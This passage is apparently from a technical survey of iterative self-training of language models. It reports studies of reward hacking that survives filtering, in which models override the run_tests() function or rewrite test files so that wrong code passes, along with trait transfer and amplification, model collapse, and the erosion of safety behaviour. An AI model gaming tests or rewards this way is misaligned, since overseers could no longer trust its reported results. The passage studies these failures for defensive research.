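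Extending the earlier example shows how such data might increase cheating. Suppose the system prompt makes the model consider cheating in 60% of attempts, and it still cheats in 45% of those. That gives a hack rate of 27%, close to the observed one. After perfect filtering, 33 of every 73 remaining examples, or 45%, contain reasoning about cheating. Without the system prompt, the model used to reason this way only 10% of the time, so training pushes that rate up towards 45%.

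Every example still ends honestly, so a model that copied the data exactly would never hack. But a short fine-tuning run may change the model's reasoning more than its actions. Without the system prompt, the model originally considered cheating in 10% of attempts and followed through in 45% of those, for a hack rate of 4.5%. Once it considers cheating in 45% of attempts, the hack rate rises unless training also cuts the chance of following through from 45% to 10% or less.

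This account also fits the results Azarbal and colleagues got when they trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's responses. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. A model that already considers cheating most of the time has less to learn from the reasoning than from the honest endings. In every model, deleting the system prompt led to more hacking than keeping it.

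The researchers did not run the direct test, which would be to train on the programs without the reasoning. They also reported that the honest examples produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks alone. That comparison overstates the effect, because the ordinary training kept the system prompt, so the model could have learned to hack only when told to. Azarbal and colleagues do not think this mechanism explains the reward hacking seen in leading models.

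Many methods for repairing failures in filtered retraining also change the prompt, as STaR does when it deletes its hint before training. The model then learns to use whatever style of reasoning the hint encouraged when it answers the ordinary prompt, even if every final answer is right.

### Recontextualization

Reversing this change of prompt can reduce hacking. A larger team that included all three researchers tested this in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2025). In *recontextualization*, the model generates responses under a prompt that discourages a misbehaviour, then trains on them under a prompt that permits or requests it. For example, the first prompt may forbid hard-coding the test cases, while the second tells the model to do anything to pass them.

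The method is meant for filters and rewards with known flaws that are hard to fix. If a hack gets past the filter, training links it to a prompt that asked for a hack, so the hack influences behaviour less under ordinary prompts. If the response is honest, the model practises being honest even when the prompt allows it to cheat.

In one experiment, users' requests came with a crude scoring rule, such as counting keywords. The researchers drew 50 responses per request from GPT-4.1-mini and fine-tuned the model on those that scored best. When the same prompt was used for generation and training, the model learned to exploit the rule, even if the prompt told it not to. Training under a more permissive prompt than the one used for generation reduced exploitation below its starting level. A general instruction to overfit to the scoring rule worked better than one that named the specific cheat,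 so a team may not need to know exactly how its filter will fail.

The test closest to repeated filtered retraining used three rounds of expert iteration on an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The reward favoured both good answers and *sycophancy*, or telling users what they want to hear. Averaged over three runs, recontextualization produced answers of about the same quality as standard training, with less sycophancy.

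In an early reinforcement learning experiment with a weak lie detector, recontextualization appeared to reduce deception, but the researchers later found that random replacement prompts worked about as well. The mismatch between the original and replacement prompts had caused the algorithm to skip many updates, which limited how far the model could change. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary training cut deception from 11.2% to 4.4%, while recontextualization cut it only to 6.0%. Recontextualization also slightly weakened instruction following in some experiments, which is unsurprising when the training responses do not follow their prompts.

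### Attempted hacks that pass the filter

Hacking can also survive a perfect filter without a change to the prompt. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) removed every hack during reinforcement learning, and hacking still took over in four of ten runs.

In one experiment, Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, was trained on 992 programming problems for 400 steps of GRPO. The model wrote programs without reasoning first. The prompt named the function that checked each program, `run_tests()`. If the model's program defined a function with the same name, that function replaced the real tests. Without any countermeasure, programs that used this hack came to outnumber correct solutions in all ten runs.

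Wong and colleagues counted a response as a hack if it passed its own version of the tests but failed the real ones. Their filter identified every hack and left it out of the policy update, a method they call *screening*. Responses that replaced the tests but also solved the problem stayed in, as did responses that replaced the tests and failed even their own version. Both kinds became more common during training. Wong and colleagues explain that, without a penalty, the model does not learn that the hack is bad.

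Screening could even encourage the model to replace the tests. Suppose it solves 20% of problems whether or not it does so, and its own tests accept 90% of its wrong programs.

| 100 responses of each kind | Solve the problem | Pass only the fake tests | Fail | Share rewarded after screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the tests alone | 20 | 0 | 80 | 20% |
| Replace the tests | 20 | 72 | 8 | 71% |

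Screening removes the 72 hacks. Of the 28 remaining responses that replaced the tests, 20 are correct, so replacing the tests appears to be correlated with success. GRPO compares responses to the same problem, so it makes replacing the tests more common. Once 90% of responses replace the tests, about 65% of all responses are hacks, although none of those hacks contributed to an update.

A penalty avoids this distortion. In Wong and colleagues' setup, a correct program earned 3.0 points plus 0.5 for compiling. A hack also earned 3.5 points, but the standard penalty subtracted 3.0, leaving it with 0.5, the same as an ordinary failure. With this penalty, responses in the example that replace the tests would earn the same average reward as the others.

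SFT on correct solutions alone is less exposed than screening. It would use 20 responses from each row of the table, so selection would not make the habit of replacing the tests more or less common. DPO is exposed if the team deletes the hacks before forming pairs, because responses that replaced the tests would then be common among the preferred examples and rare among the dispreferred ones. Keeping the hacks as dispreferred responses corrects this imbalance. A team can also reject every response that tampers with the tests, even if it solves the problem. Wong and colleagues did something similar in later experiments, pairing screening with a more sensitive detector that also removed many attempted hacks.

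*Steering RL Training* (2025), a shorter experiment by the same researchers, had made screening look safer. It used three runs of 200 steps, and perfect screening left a hack rate of only 0.9%, compared with 79% without countermeasures, although attempted hacks were already increasing. Even if the longer training made no difference and each run had a 40% chance of a takeover, there would be a 22% chance of seeing none in three runs.

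### Why cleaning the data worked in Countdown-Code

In another experiment, removing the hacks was enough. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) cleaned the data once, before SFT, and then ran reinforcement learning with the loophole open. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. It wrote its solution in one file, and a second file contained the test. It could edit both, so it could pass by changing the target or by rewriting the test to accept anything. The researchers checked the arithmetic separately but didn't use that check as the training reward.

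A stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote 16,000 solutions for SFT, and 15,599 passed the editable test. About 1.2% of these, roughly 190, were hacks. Khalifa and colleagues trained several models on this set and then applied reinforcement learning with GRPO. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had not learned to hack under reinforcement learning alone. After SFT on the contaminated data, it still almost never hacked, but the subsequent reinforcement learning raised its hack rate to 96.3%.

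SFT also influenced how the model cheated. It nearly always rewrote the test, as o4-mini sometimes had. A smaller Qwen model that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, without prior SFT, changed the target number instead.

When the researchers removed the hacks before SFT and repeated the same reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero. The model solved about 78% of the problems honestly, the best result of any condition they tested.

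Several differences in design could explain why removing hacks worked here but failed in four of Wong and colleagues' runs:

- **What was left in the data.** o4-mini sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution, so its correct solutions probably contained little tampering. Removing the hacks would then have removed almost every example of the habit. In Wong and colleagues' experiment, the same model often tampered and solved the problem in one response, and those responses stayed in.
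- **What the model would have done anyway.** Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not hack under reinforcement learning alone, so the SFT data only had to avoid introducing the habit. Qwen3-4B discovered the programming loophole in every unfiltered run.
- **How often honest work paid.** Qwen3-4B began by solving about 20% of its training problems. When Wong and colleagues substituted easier ones, of which it could solve 49%, hacking took over in 60% of unfiltered runs instead of all of them. The honest success rate in Countdown-Code was much higher by the end of training.

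The second difference limits how far the Countdown-Code result applies. Khalifa and colleagues tested cleaning on only one model, and two of the eight models they trained with reinforcement learning alone learned to hack without any demonstrations. Clean SFT data may not protect a model that can discover the loophole on its own. A multi-round loop gives the model more chances to discover it, because each round samples from a changed policy while the loophole remains open.

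### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the cases so far, the influence that survived filtering was visible in the text, as reasoning about tests or as code that replaced them. *Subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, leaves no such trace for a reader or a filter to find. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. A system prompt tells a teacher model that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues lists of random numbers. A program discards any output that contains anything but numbers. A student model trains on the rest, without the system prompt, and sometimes names cats as its favourite animal.

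Cloud and colleagues found that the preference passed between models with the same starting weights, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, for example. The reason is easiest to see for a small change and a squared-error loss. Let the student have weights θ₀ and the teacher θ₀ + Δ. On any input, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. One training step towards the teacher's output, with learning rate η, changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

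Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. This guarantee no longer holds if the student starts from different weights, because its derivatives are then different. The result concerns the overall direction in weight space, so any particular trait may not transfer.

Later work has found that a shared starting point helps greatly but is not necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many students on number sequences and counted how many preferred the target animal more strongly than every comparison student did. When teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, 97% of students passed this test, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different initial weights and saw their pretraining data in a different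 order, 19% passed, with a median gain of 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Transfer was strongest with an intermediate number of added weights and disappeared when they trained the whole model. Transfer also depended on the prompt. In one case, a preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the system prompt was the same in training and testing, but only to 12.9% when the test had no system prompt. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a much smaller model, so LoRA is not always required.

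Traits more serious than a favourite animal can pass to students this way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, altered a teacher's internal activity so that it tried to cheat in every game against a chess engine it could not beat fairly. They then trained students built from the same base model on 100,000 number sequences generated by the teacher. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the cheating tendency. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position, which carry more information than the sampled text used in ordinary SFT.

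Ordinary SFT was enough in another of their experiments. They trained a teacher to count letters with 97.6% accuracy, then trained a student on its answers to unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%. Training on the original model's answers to the same instructions instead left it at 26.6%.

Self-training meets the condition of a shared starting point almost by definition. If the loop restarts from the original weights each round, the student and the model that wrote its training data both started from the same weights. If the loop continues from the previous model, the two are identical at first, so there is no difference to transfer, but any trait from earlier rounds is already in the weights. In both designs, a check on final answers cannot detect a trait that does not affect those answers. Corrections written by an unrelated model carry less of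 this risk.

In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, the students always showed the trait less strongly than their teachers. If each round's students became the next round's teachers, a trait that passed only because teacher and student shared a starting point would probably fade, unless something else in the loop favoured it, such as a filter that accepted it more often.

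## What passes from one round to the next

Whether a habit fades or grows over several rounds depends partly on what the team carries from one round to the next. Each round produces a new model and a new set of training examples. The team can start the next round from the original model or the new one, and can train it on only the new examples or on all the examples collected so far.

### Data, weights or both

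Suppose each round produces 750 accepted solutions, as in the small example, and training makes one pass over its data. After five rounds, the four combinations compare as follows.

| Weights | Data | Examples processed in all | Examples that trained the final weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | Replace | 3,750 | 750, all from round 5 |
| Restart | Accumulate | 11,250 | 3,750, each used once |
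| Continue | Replace | 3,750 | 3,750, each used once |
| Continue | Accumulate | 11,250 | 3,750, with those from round 1 used five times |

STaR fits the first row, *CUA-Master* the second and HS-STaR the third. *EVO-WAM* (2026), a method for models that generate both video and actions, continues from the latest weights and trains on the original data plus the accepted data from every round. According to the paper, it keeps the old data to preserve variety and limit how far the training data shifts between updates.

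Suppose 20 of the 750 solutions from the first round use an invalid shortcut. If the team restarts and replaces the data, the shortcut survives only if each new model uses it and the filter accepts it again. If the team accumulates data, the 20 bad solutions stay in every later training set, although their share falls from 2.7% to 0.5% by the fifth round if the filter accepts no new ones. If the team continues from the latest model, the shortcut can stay in the weights even after the team discards the 20 solutions.

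A mistake is also harder to undo when each round continues training the previous round's model, because the team has to return to the last model from before the mistake and repeat every round since. If each round restarts from the original model, the team can delete the bad solutions and train that model again, though it also has to look for later solutions that picked up the shortcut.

Some loops keep or discard the new weights after each round. *ImproveAnyTask* (2026), an automated training system, continues from the new model only if its validation score has improved, and otherwise returns to the previous one. This prevents a drop in validation score from carrying over, but a model that has learned a shortcut is still kept if its score improves, whether or not the shortcut caused the improvement.

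### Continuing usually gave higher accuracy

Koh and colleagues directly compared restarting training each round with continuing from the previous round's model, in loops that check final answers. Averaged over all their experiments, continuing raised the accuracy of basic STaR from 73.6% to 79.0% and used 16.4% less compute. In a version that trains on every correct solution, it raised accuracy from 67.8% to 78.8% and used 37.9% less compute.

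Much of the gain from continued training came from one data set, the yes-or-no causal reasoning questions, on which basic STaR scored 53.4% with restarts and 94.2% with continued training. On the other five main data sets, continued training added between 0.5 and 3.8 points.

The comparison also mixes the benefit of keeping the old weights with the benefit of more training. Each restarted model trained only on the latest round's examples. In basic STaR, the target was 320 examples in the first round and grew by 20% each round. By the tenth round, a restarted model would have trained on about 1,650 examples and a continued one on about 8,300. A restart on all the data collected so far would have made a fairer comparison, but Koh and colleagues did not include one. They also reported each method at its best round, so a later decline would not appear in their figures. The results favour continuing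 for a team that wants higher accuracy within a few rounds, but they don't measure drift.

### Seven traits in a loop without a filter

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether a trait grows when models train repeatedly on their predecessors' outputs. An operation is *idempotent* if repeating it has no further effect. They first fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples that showed one of seven traits:

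- *bliss*, a mystical and emotionally effusive tone
- *lucky*, a superstitious optimism
- *hopelessness*
- *sycophancy*
- *misanthropy*, or cynicism about human nature
- *misalignment*, which they seeded with risky financial advice
- *NVIDIA bear*, pessimism about the chipmaker's stock

This seeded model wrote the first training set, and each model trained on one set wrote the next. No filter removed bad outputs. GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 questions per trait on a scale from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a run as *amplification* if the trait score was at least 15 points above the seeded model's in the fourth round or later. They chose 15 points to stay above the random variation between runs.

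In the main supervised fine-tuning (SFT) experiments, models answered questions about personal dilemmas, and every round restarted from the original model. Traits mostly faded or stayed level. With 250 or 1,000 new examples per round, the bliss score stayed roughly steady, and in some runs the trait lasted for at least 20 rounds without growing.

The exceptions were sensitive to very small changes. The lucky trait grew with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 new examples per round, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth round.

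Roe and colleagues repeated the SFT settings that had produced amplification, using new random seeds. With the same seeded model, 43 of 170 runs amplified the trait, but only 1 of 170 did when they also retrained the seeded model. The second figure makes amplification look more fragile than it is, because many of the retrained models barely had the trait to begin with. For hopelessness, increasing the number of seed examples from 14 to 16 moved the seeded model's trait level from the 5% threshold to the 40% threshold. Once a model did have the hopelessness trait, amplification recurred in 20 of 30 runs.

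**Document training.** Here the models wrote free-form documents that continued neutral opening lines, such as one about a teenager winning a science competition. Four models trained on these documents, again with restarts. Of 270 trials, 12 showed amplification: five for bliss, five for NVIDIA bear and two for misalignment. In the clearest cases, the trait grew with 30 documents per round but faded or stayed level with 50.

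In the main DPO experiments, each round started from the previous round's model, with preferred responses from the latest model and dispreferred ones from the original. The lucky and bliss traits grew reliably across a wide range of settings, sometimes until nearly every response was an extreme case. Misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment very little. When each round restarted from the original model, growth almost disappeared. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large data set, and even there the trait stopped growing after the second round.

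### Why continued DPO amplified the traits

A simple calculation shows why the starting point matters. Let g be the difference in log-odds of showing the trait between the latest model and the original. Suppose that one DPO pass on the latest model's outputs against the original's adds a fixed share k of that difference to whichever model it starts from. Then

continue: new g = (1 + k) g  
restart: new g = k g.

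With k = 0.5, a trait that appears in 10% of the original model's responses and 20% of the seeded model's changes as follows.

| Responses with the trait after round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 20% | 27% | 41% | 63% | 87% |
| Restart | 20% | 14% | 12% | 11% | 10% |

If each round continues training the model from the previous round, the trait grows for any positive k. If each round restarts from the original model, the trait grows only when a single pass reproduces more than the whole difference, which would take stronger training.

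Continued training alone was not enough to amplify a trait. Continued training on documents did not amplify it in the one model Roe and colleagues tested, and continued SFT for hopelessness looked much like SFT with restarts. SFT teaches a model to match its predecessor, whereas this form of DPO also pushes it away from the original model. The trait still grew when the dispreferred responses came from the model two rounds back, so it was enough for newer outputs to be preferred over older ones.

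DPO in a filtered loop usually doesn't favor newer outputs in this way. In HS-STaR, for example, the same model writes both the passing and the failing response. Training then reinforces any feature that is more common in passing responses, so the rapid growth in Roe and colleagues' DPO experiments may overstate the risk for most traits.

The SFT results may understate how much of a trait carries over between rounds, because no filter favoured the trait. Suppose a filter accepts 88% of responses that show a trait and 80% of those that don't. By the odds rule, the trait's odds grow by a factor of 1.1 each round, so its share rises from 20% to 39% after ten rounds of exact copying. Real copying may lose some of the trait, as it did in many of the SFT runs.

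### The cost in coherence

When a trait did grow, the writing usually got worse. One lucky model ended up producing almost nothing but emojis, and documents from a misaligned model became short and repetitive. DPO lowered coherence scores less, although sentences were much shorter by the fourth round.

Roe and colleagues see this loss of coherence as a natural deterrent, since people would probably notice that a model had become useless. Sycophancy is a worrying exception, because some of the amplified models stayed superficially fluent while praising users' plans to stop taking medication or to replace surgery with essential oils. The experiments used small data sets, single-turn prompts and LoRA fine-tuning, so they provide little evidence about how often such amplification would occur in a large commercial pipeline.

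OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless habit that spread in such a pipeline. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the data sets OpenAI audited, that reward tended to score responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other responses to the same problem. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

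The habit also spread to responses without the personality. According to OpenAI, reinforcement learning carried it over, and developers then strengthened it by reusing some of the rollouts as SFT data. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI found many examples in its SFT data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have affected it directly. OpenAI dropped the reward and filtered its training data to remove the creature words, which a check for correct answers would have missed.

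### Model collapse and the value of old data

Training on a model's own outputs can also make rare content disappear. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) named this effect *model collapse* and demonstrated it in language models and two other kinds of generative model. The term refers to a loss across successive models, not to the sudden failure of a single reinforcement learning run.

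Chance alone can eliminate a rare response. Suppose a model gives a valid response once in 1,000 attempts, and each round trains the next model on 1,000 samples from the current one. There is a 37% chance that the first sample doesn't include the response, and a model that copies that sample exactly can never produce it again. The chance that the response has disappeared rises to about 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two other sources of error that also build up over rounds: the model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may fail to find the best fit.

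In this example, each new sample replaces the last. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data with accumulating it. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. They then had each model generate a new collection of the same size, and trained a freshly initialised model on either that collection alone or all the collections so far, including the original. The error on held-out stories rose with every round when they replaced the data, but stayed level or fell when they accumulated it.

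The larger training set explains only part of this benefit. In another test, Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the data each round but let the synthetic set grow to match the size of the accumulated one. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

They also proved a bound for linear regression. If each round uses only a new synthetic set of constant size, every fit adds the same amount of random error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. With accumulated data, the newest set in round i makes up only 1/i of the total, so its random error moves the fit about 1/i as far and adds about 1/i² as much squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table gives the resulting error as a multiple of the first model's error, and the figures for accumulated data are upper limits.

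| Rounds | Replace, constant size | Replace, growing size | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

Accumulation did not prevent all damage in practice. In a sequence of face-generating models, the error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared. Even when the damage is limited, more synthetic data doesn't necessarily help. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that a synthetic share as small as 0.1% can stop a model from improving further as its training set grows.

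These results carry over only partly to retraining on checked attempts. The models in the story experiments started from random weights each round, so they learned language only from the current training set, while a fine-tuned model starts with what it learned in pretraining. A filtered loop also reuses the same tasks and answer key each round, which supply outside information that a loop of unchecked text lacks. Collapse studies measure how well a model reproduces the full range of its original data, whereas a team that retrains on correct solutions wants wrong answers to disappear. Rare but valid methods can still vanish by chance, and an answer check won't bring them back. Keeping old solutions is an easy way to preserve these methods.

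### Self-training larger language models

Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, looked for the same decline in larger models. They used OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, whose original training text is public. In each of three rounds, the current model wrote one billion tokens of general text and then continued training on them. Each new round kept the previous round's weights but replaced its text.

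| Average score on six benchmarks | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 |
| 13 billion parameters | 65.3 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 63.6 |

These figures come from runs in which the models wrote without a prompt. Starting each text with 3 or 64 tokens from the original data led to similar declines. After three rounds, all the models also predicted the original training text less well. To check the training procedure, Nakamura and colleagues instead trained the smaller model on one billion tokens of OLMo-2's second-stage training data, and its score rose to 60.6. The self-written text probably caused the decline, and GPT-4o's comparisons support this explanation. In the smaller model's unprompted runs, GPT-4o preferred the synthetic text to the original data in 10.8% of comparisons in the first round and 1.4%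 in the third.

The researchers also tried filtering, but only for one round and only on the smaller model. The model wrote three times as much text as it needed, and the researchers kept the third that was most predictable to the model, the least predictable third or the middle third. The average scores were 59.8, 59.5 and 59.9, respectively. Filtering may have prevented some of the decline, but it produced no gain over the original score of 59.9.

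This filter used the model's own probabilities and could not check whether a statement was true. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about filters that use an answer key or a test suite. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that successful self-improvement probably depends on outside knowledge that people build into the process. Their experiments are consistent with that conclusion but did not test it, because none of their loops included such knowledge.

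### Error that falls and then rises

A loop can improve for a few rounds even without new labels from outside. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) explains how this happens in a simple case of self-distillation. The first model fits a linear regression to noisy labels. In every later round, the current model labels fresh inputs, and a new model is fitted from scratch to those labels alone, with no filtering.

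The analysis applies when the model has more coefficients than training examples. Each fit can then capture only part of its predecessor, and it loses noise and real signal at different rates. Let τ = p/n − 1, where p is the number of coefficients and n the number of examples per round. Let r be the size of the signal, and let s measure how much the inputs vary in the direction that carries it, compared with 1 in every other direction. Each fit keeps a share s/(s + τ) of the signal, so after t rounds the error from lost signal is

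r²s · [1 − (s/(s + τ))ᵗ⁺¹]².

Each round divides the error from noise by 1 + τ, and the new fit adds a small amount of error. In one illustrative case, s = 25, r = 1, there are twice as many coefficients as examples, and the initial label noise has a variance of 4.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error from noise | 4.04 | 2.05 | 1.06 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
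| Error from lost signal | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 1.10 | 3.07 |
| Total | 4.07 | 2.20 | 1.37 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 3.11 |

The model is best after three rounds. If the loop runs forever, the signal vanishes and the error approaches 25, far worse than at the start. Weak signals disappear first. After three rounds, a signal with s = 25 keeps 85% of its original strength, while one with s = 2 keeps 20%.

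Wu and colleagues found the same curve in an image classifier that started from moderately noisy labels. With much noisier labels, the error kept falling for longer because there was more noise to remove. *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (2025) reports that the benefit for a simple classifier also levels off after a few rounds, and that for some data, further rounds can reduce the model to random guessing. An answer key adds information every round, so a filtered loop need not lose its signal in this way. Still, the analysis is a reason not to treat two or three good rounds as evidence that the next will help.

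A similar gap between strong and weak abilities can develop even when the answers are checked. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models write their own training questions and used a stronger model to check the answers. Each round, they restarted from the same base model and trained it on all the checked data so far. They estimated the models' skills with a statistical method from educational testing. An eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model improved at some kinds of problem it already handled well, such as those about money, and got worse in some of its weak areas, including algebra and scheduling.

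The checked answers and the restarts did not prevent this, probably because the model chose the questions and tended to write ones it could already solve. To address this, Luo and colleagues aim new questions at the skills behind the model's failures, then keep the questions on which its plausible answers disagree. This raised a four-billion-parameter Qwen model's average over four benchmarks from 71.1% to 72.9%, compared with 71.5% for a standard way of generating questions. The standard method also improved the average, so an overall score could easily conceal a skill that was getting worse. A loop with a fixed set of tasks avoids part of the problem, but easy tasks can still crowd out hard ones in its training data.

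### Replaying earlier safety examples

Continued training can also weaken behaviour that the new data doesn't cover. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two models on three harmless tasks in sequence: writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. Each stage continued from the last, but the models did not generate the data, so this was not self-training. Averaged over all six task orders, the share of harmful requests that the models answered rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral-7B and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama-3-8B.

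The rate also rose when the kind of task stayed the same. Three stages of training on code alone, which is closer to a loop that repeats one kind of task, raised it by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama. Restarting would not have avoided the problem entirely, because training on a single task raised Llama's rate from 5.8% to between 10.4% and 30.4%.

One remedy is *replay*, which mixes examples of earlier behaviour into each new training set. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added the same 500 safety examples to the 5,000 task examples at every stage. Of the safety examples, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless request that looked suspicious with a helpful answer. They compared *supervised replay*, which trains the model to reproduce the responses in these examples, with *distillation*, which trains it to match the scores that the original model gave to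 each possible next token in those responses.

The table gives averages over three task orders. "Harmful" is the share of harmful requests that the model answered, and "refused" is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that it refused.

| | Mistral: harmful | Mistral: refused | Llama: harmful | Llama: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
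| No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Supervised replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Supervised replay made both models much safer than the originals, but Mistral then refused two thirds of the harmless requests. On an easier set of harmless requests, Llama's refusals also rose, from 4.8% to 24.9%. Distillation kept both models close to their original behaviour, including its faults. It suits a team that is satisfied with the original model and wants to prevent drift, but changing the original behaviour requires supervised examples and a check on how they affect responses to ordinary requests. Scores on the three tasks were similar with and without replay, so they did not reveal the additional refusals.

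The mix of replayed examples also matters. Raising the share of harmless requests from 30% to 50% lowered Mistral's refusal rate on harmless test requests by 11 to 15 percentage points, but raised the rate at which it answered harmful ones by 1 to 6 points. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested this with only two task orders and never varied the number of replayed examples, so the best amount and mix remain unknown.

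## How many rounds help, and when gains reverse

The first round usually brings most of the improvement. Later rounds tend to add a point or two, though each requires another pass of sampling, filtering and retraining. Some reduce accuracy on new problems, even when the filter checks answers against a correct key.

### Gains by round

In *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured each round separately while keeping the amount of training data constant. In every round, they had the current model write 10 solutions to each GSM8K training problem and removed those with wrong answers. They then trained that model further on 2,000 of the remaining solutions, using at most one per problem. Each round's data replaced the previous round's. The table gives the results for Gemma2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model from Google, on 500 test problems.

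| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 41.9% | 52.5% | 56.0% | 56.9% | 57.6% |
| Pass@20 | 76.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 83.2% | 83.2% |

Two thirds of the improvement in pass@1 came in the first round. Some of that gain may come from better formatting, because the test counted an answer as correct only if it matched the key exactly. Pass@20 stopped rising after the first round, so the later rounds mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve within 20 attempts.

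The later rounds helped more than additional data from the original model. Two rounds of 2,000 solutions gave 56.0%, compared with 54.8% for training once on 4,000 of the original model's solutions. Three rounds gave 56.9%, compared with 51.6% for training once on 6,000. The answer check also mattered, since one round on 2,000 unfiltered solutions raised pass@1 only to 45.1% and lowered pass@20 to 71.6%.

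Gemma2-9B followed the same pattern, rising from 66.4% to 81.1% in the first round and then to 82.3% and 82.4%. Gains are much smaller when the model rarely succeeds. On competitive programming problems, Gemma2-2B rose from 0.90% to 1.14% over four rounds. The number of problems it solved at least once in 50 attempts rose from 8 to 13 out of 140, then fell to 11.

In 2023, Singh and colleagues found both gains and losses with ReST-EM, which restarts from the original model each round. They used Google's PaLM 2 models and kept up to 10 accepted solutions per problem. On the MATH competition problems, the largest model reached 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached 40.3%. These differences are weak evidence that the third round helped, because they are small and Singh and colleagues saw signs of random variation between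 training runs.

On APPS, a set of programming problems, nearly all the gain came in the first round. The second round lowered accuracy on APPS and on HumanEval, a benchmark the model had not trained on. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising steadily, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the decline. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, because APPS supplied only 2,342 training problems, compared with 7,500 from MATH.

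*AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write formal specifications, which define in the proof-checking language Lean what a program must do. The SFT set contained 14,928 examples based on problems from the website LeetCode. Expert iteration then added 4,564 examples based on problems from a second site, Codeforces.

After SFT and reinforcement learning, a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote at least one acceptable specification in four attempts for 82.7% of the test problems, up from 0.7%. Expert iteration accounts for only part of this gain, because a stronger model had written the LeetCode examples. The filter accepted a file only if it compiled, passed its tests and satisfied several judge models. But when the researchers reviewed 300 accepted problems by hand and then proved the programs correct, they still found errors in 22.

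### The generation-verification gap

If a model trains only on its own filtered responses, the improvement has to come from the filter. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure what the filter contributes with the *generation-verification gap*, the accuracy of the model's responses after filtering minus their accuracy before:

gap = A(filtered responses) − A(all responses).

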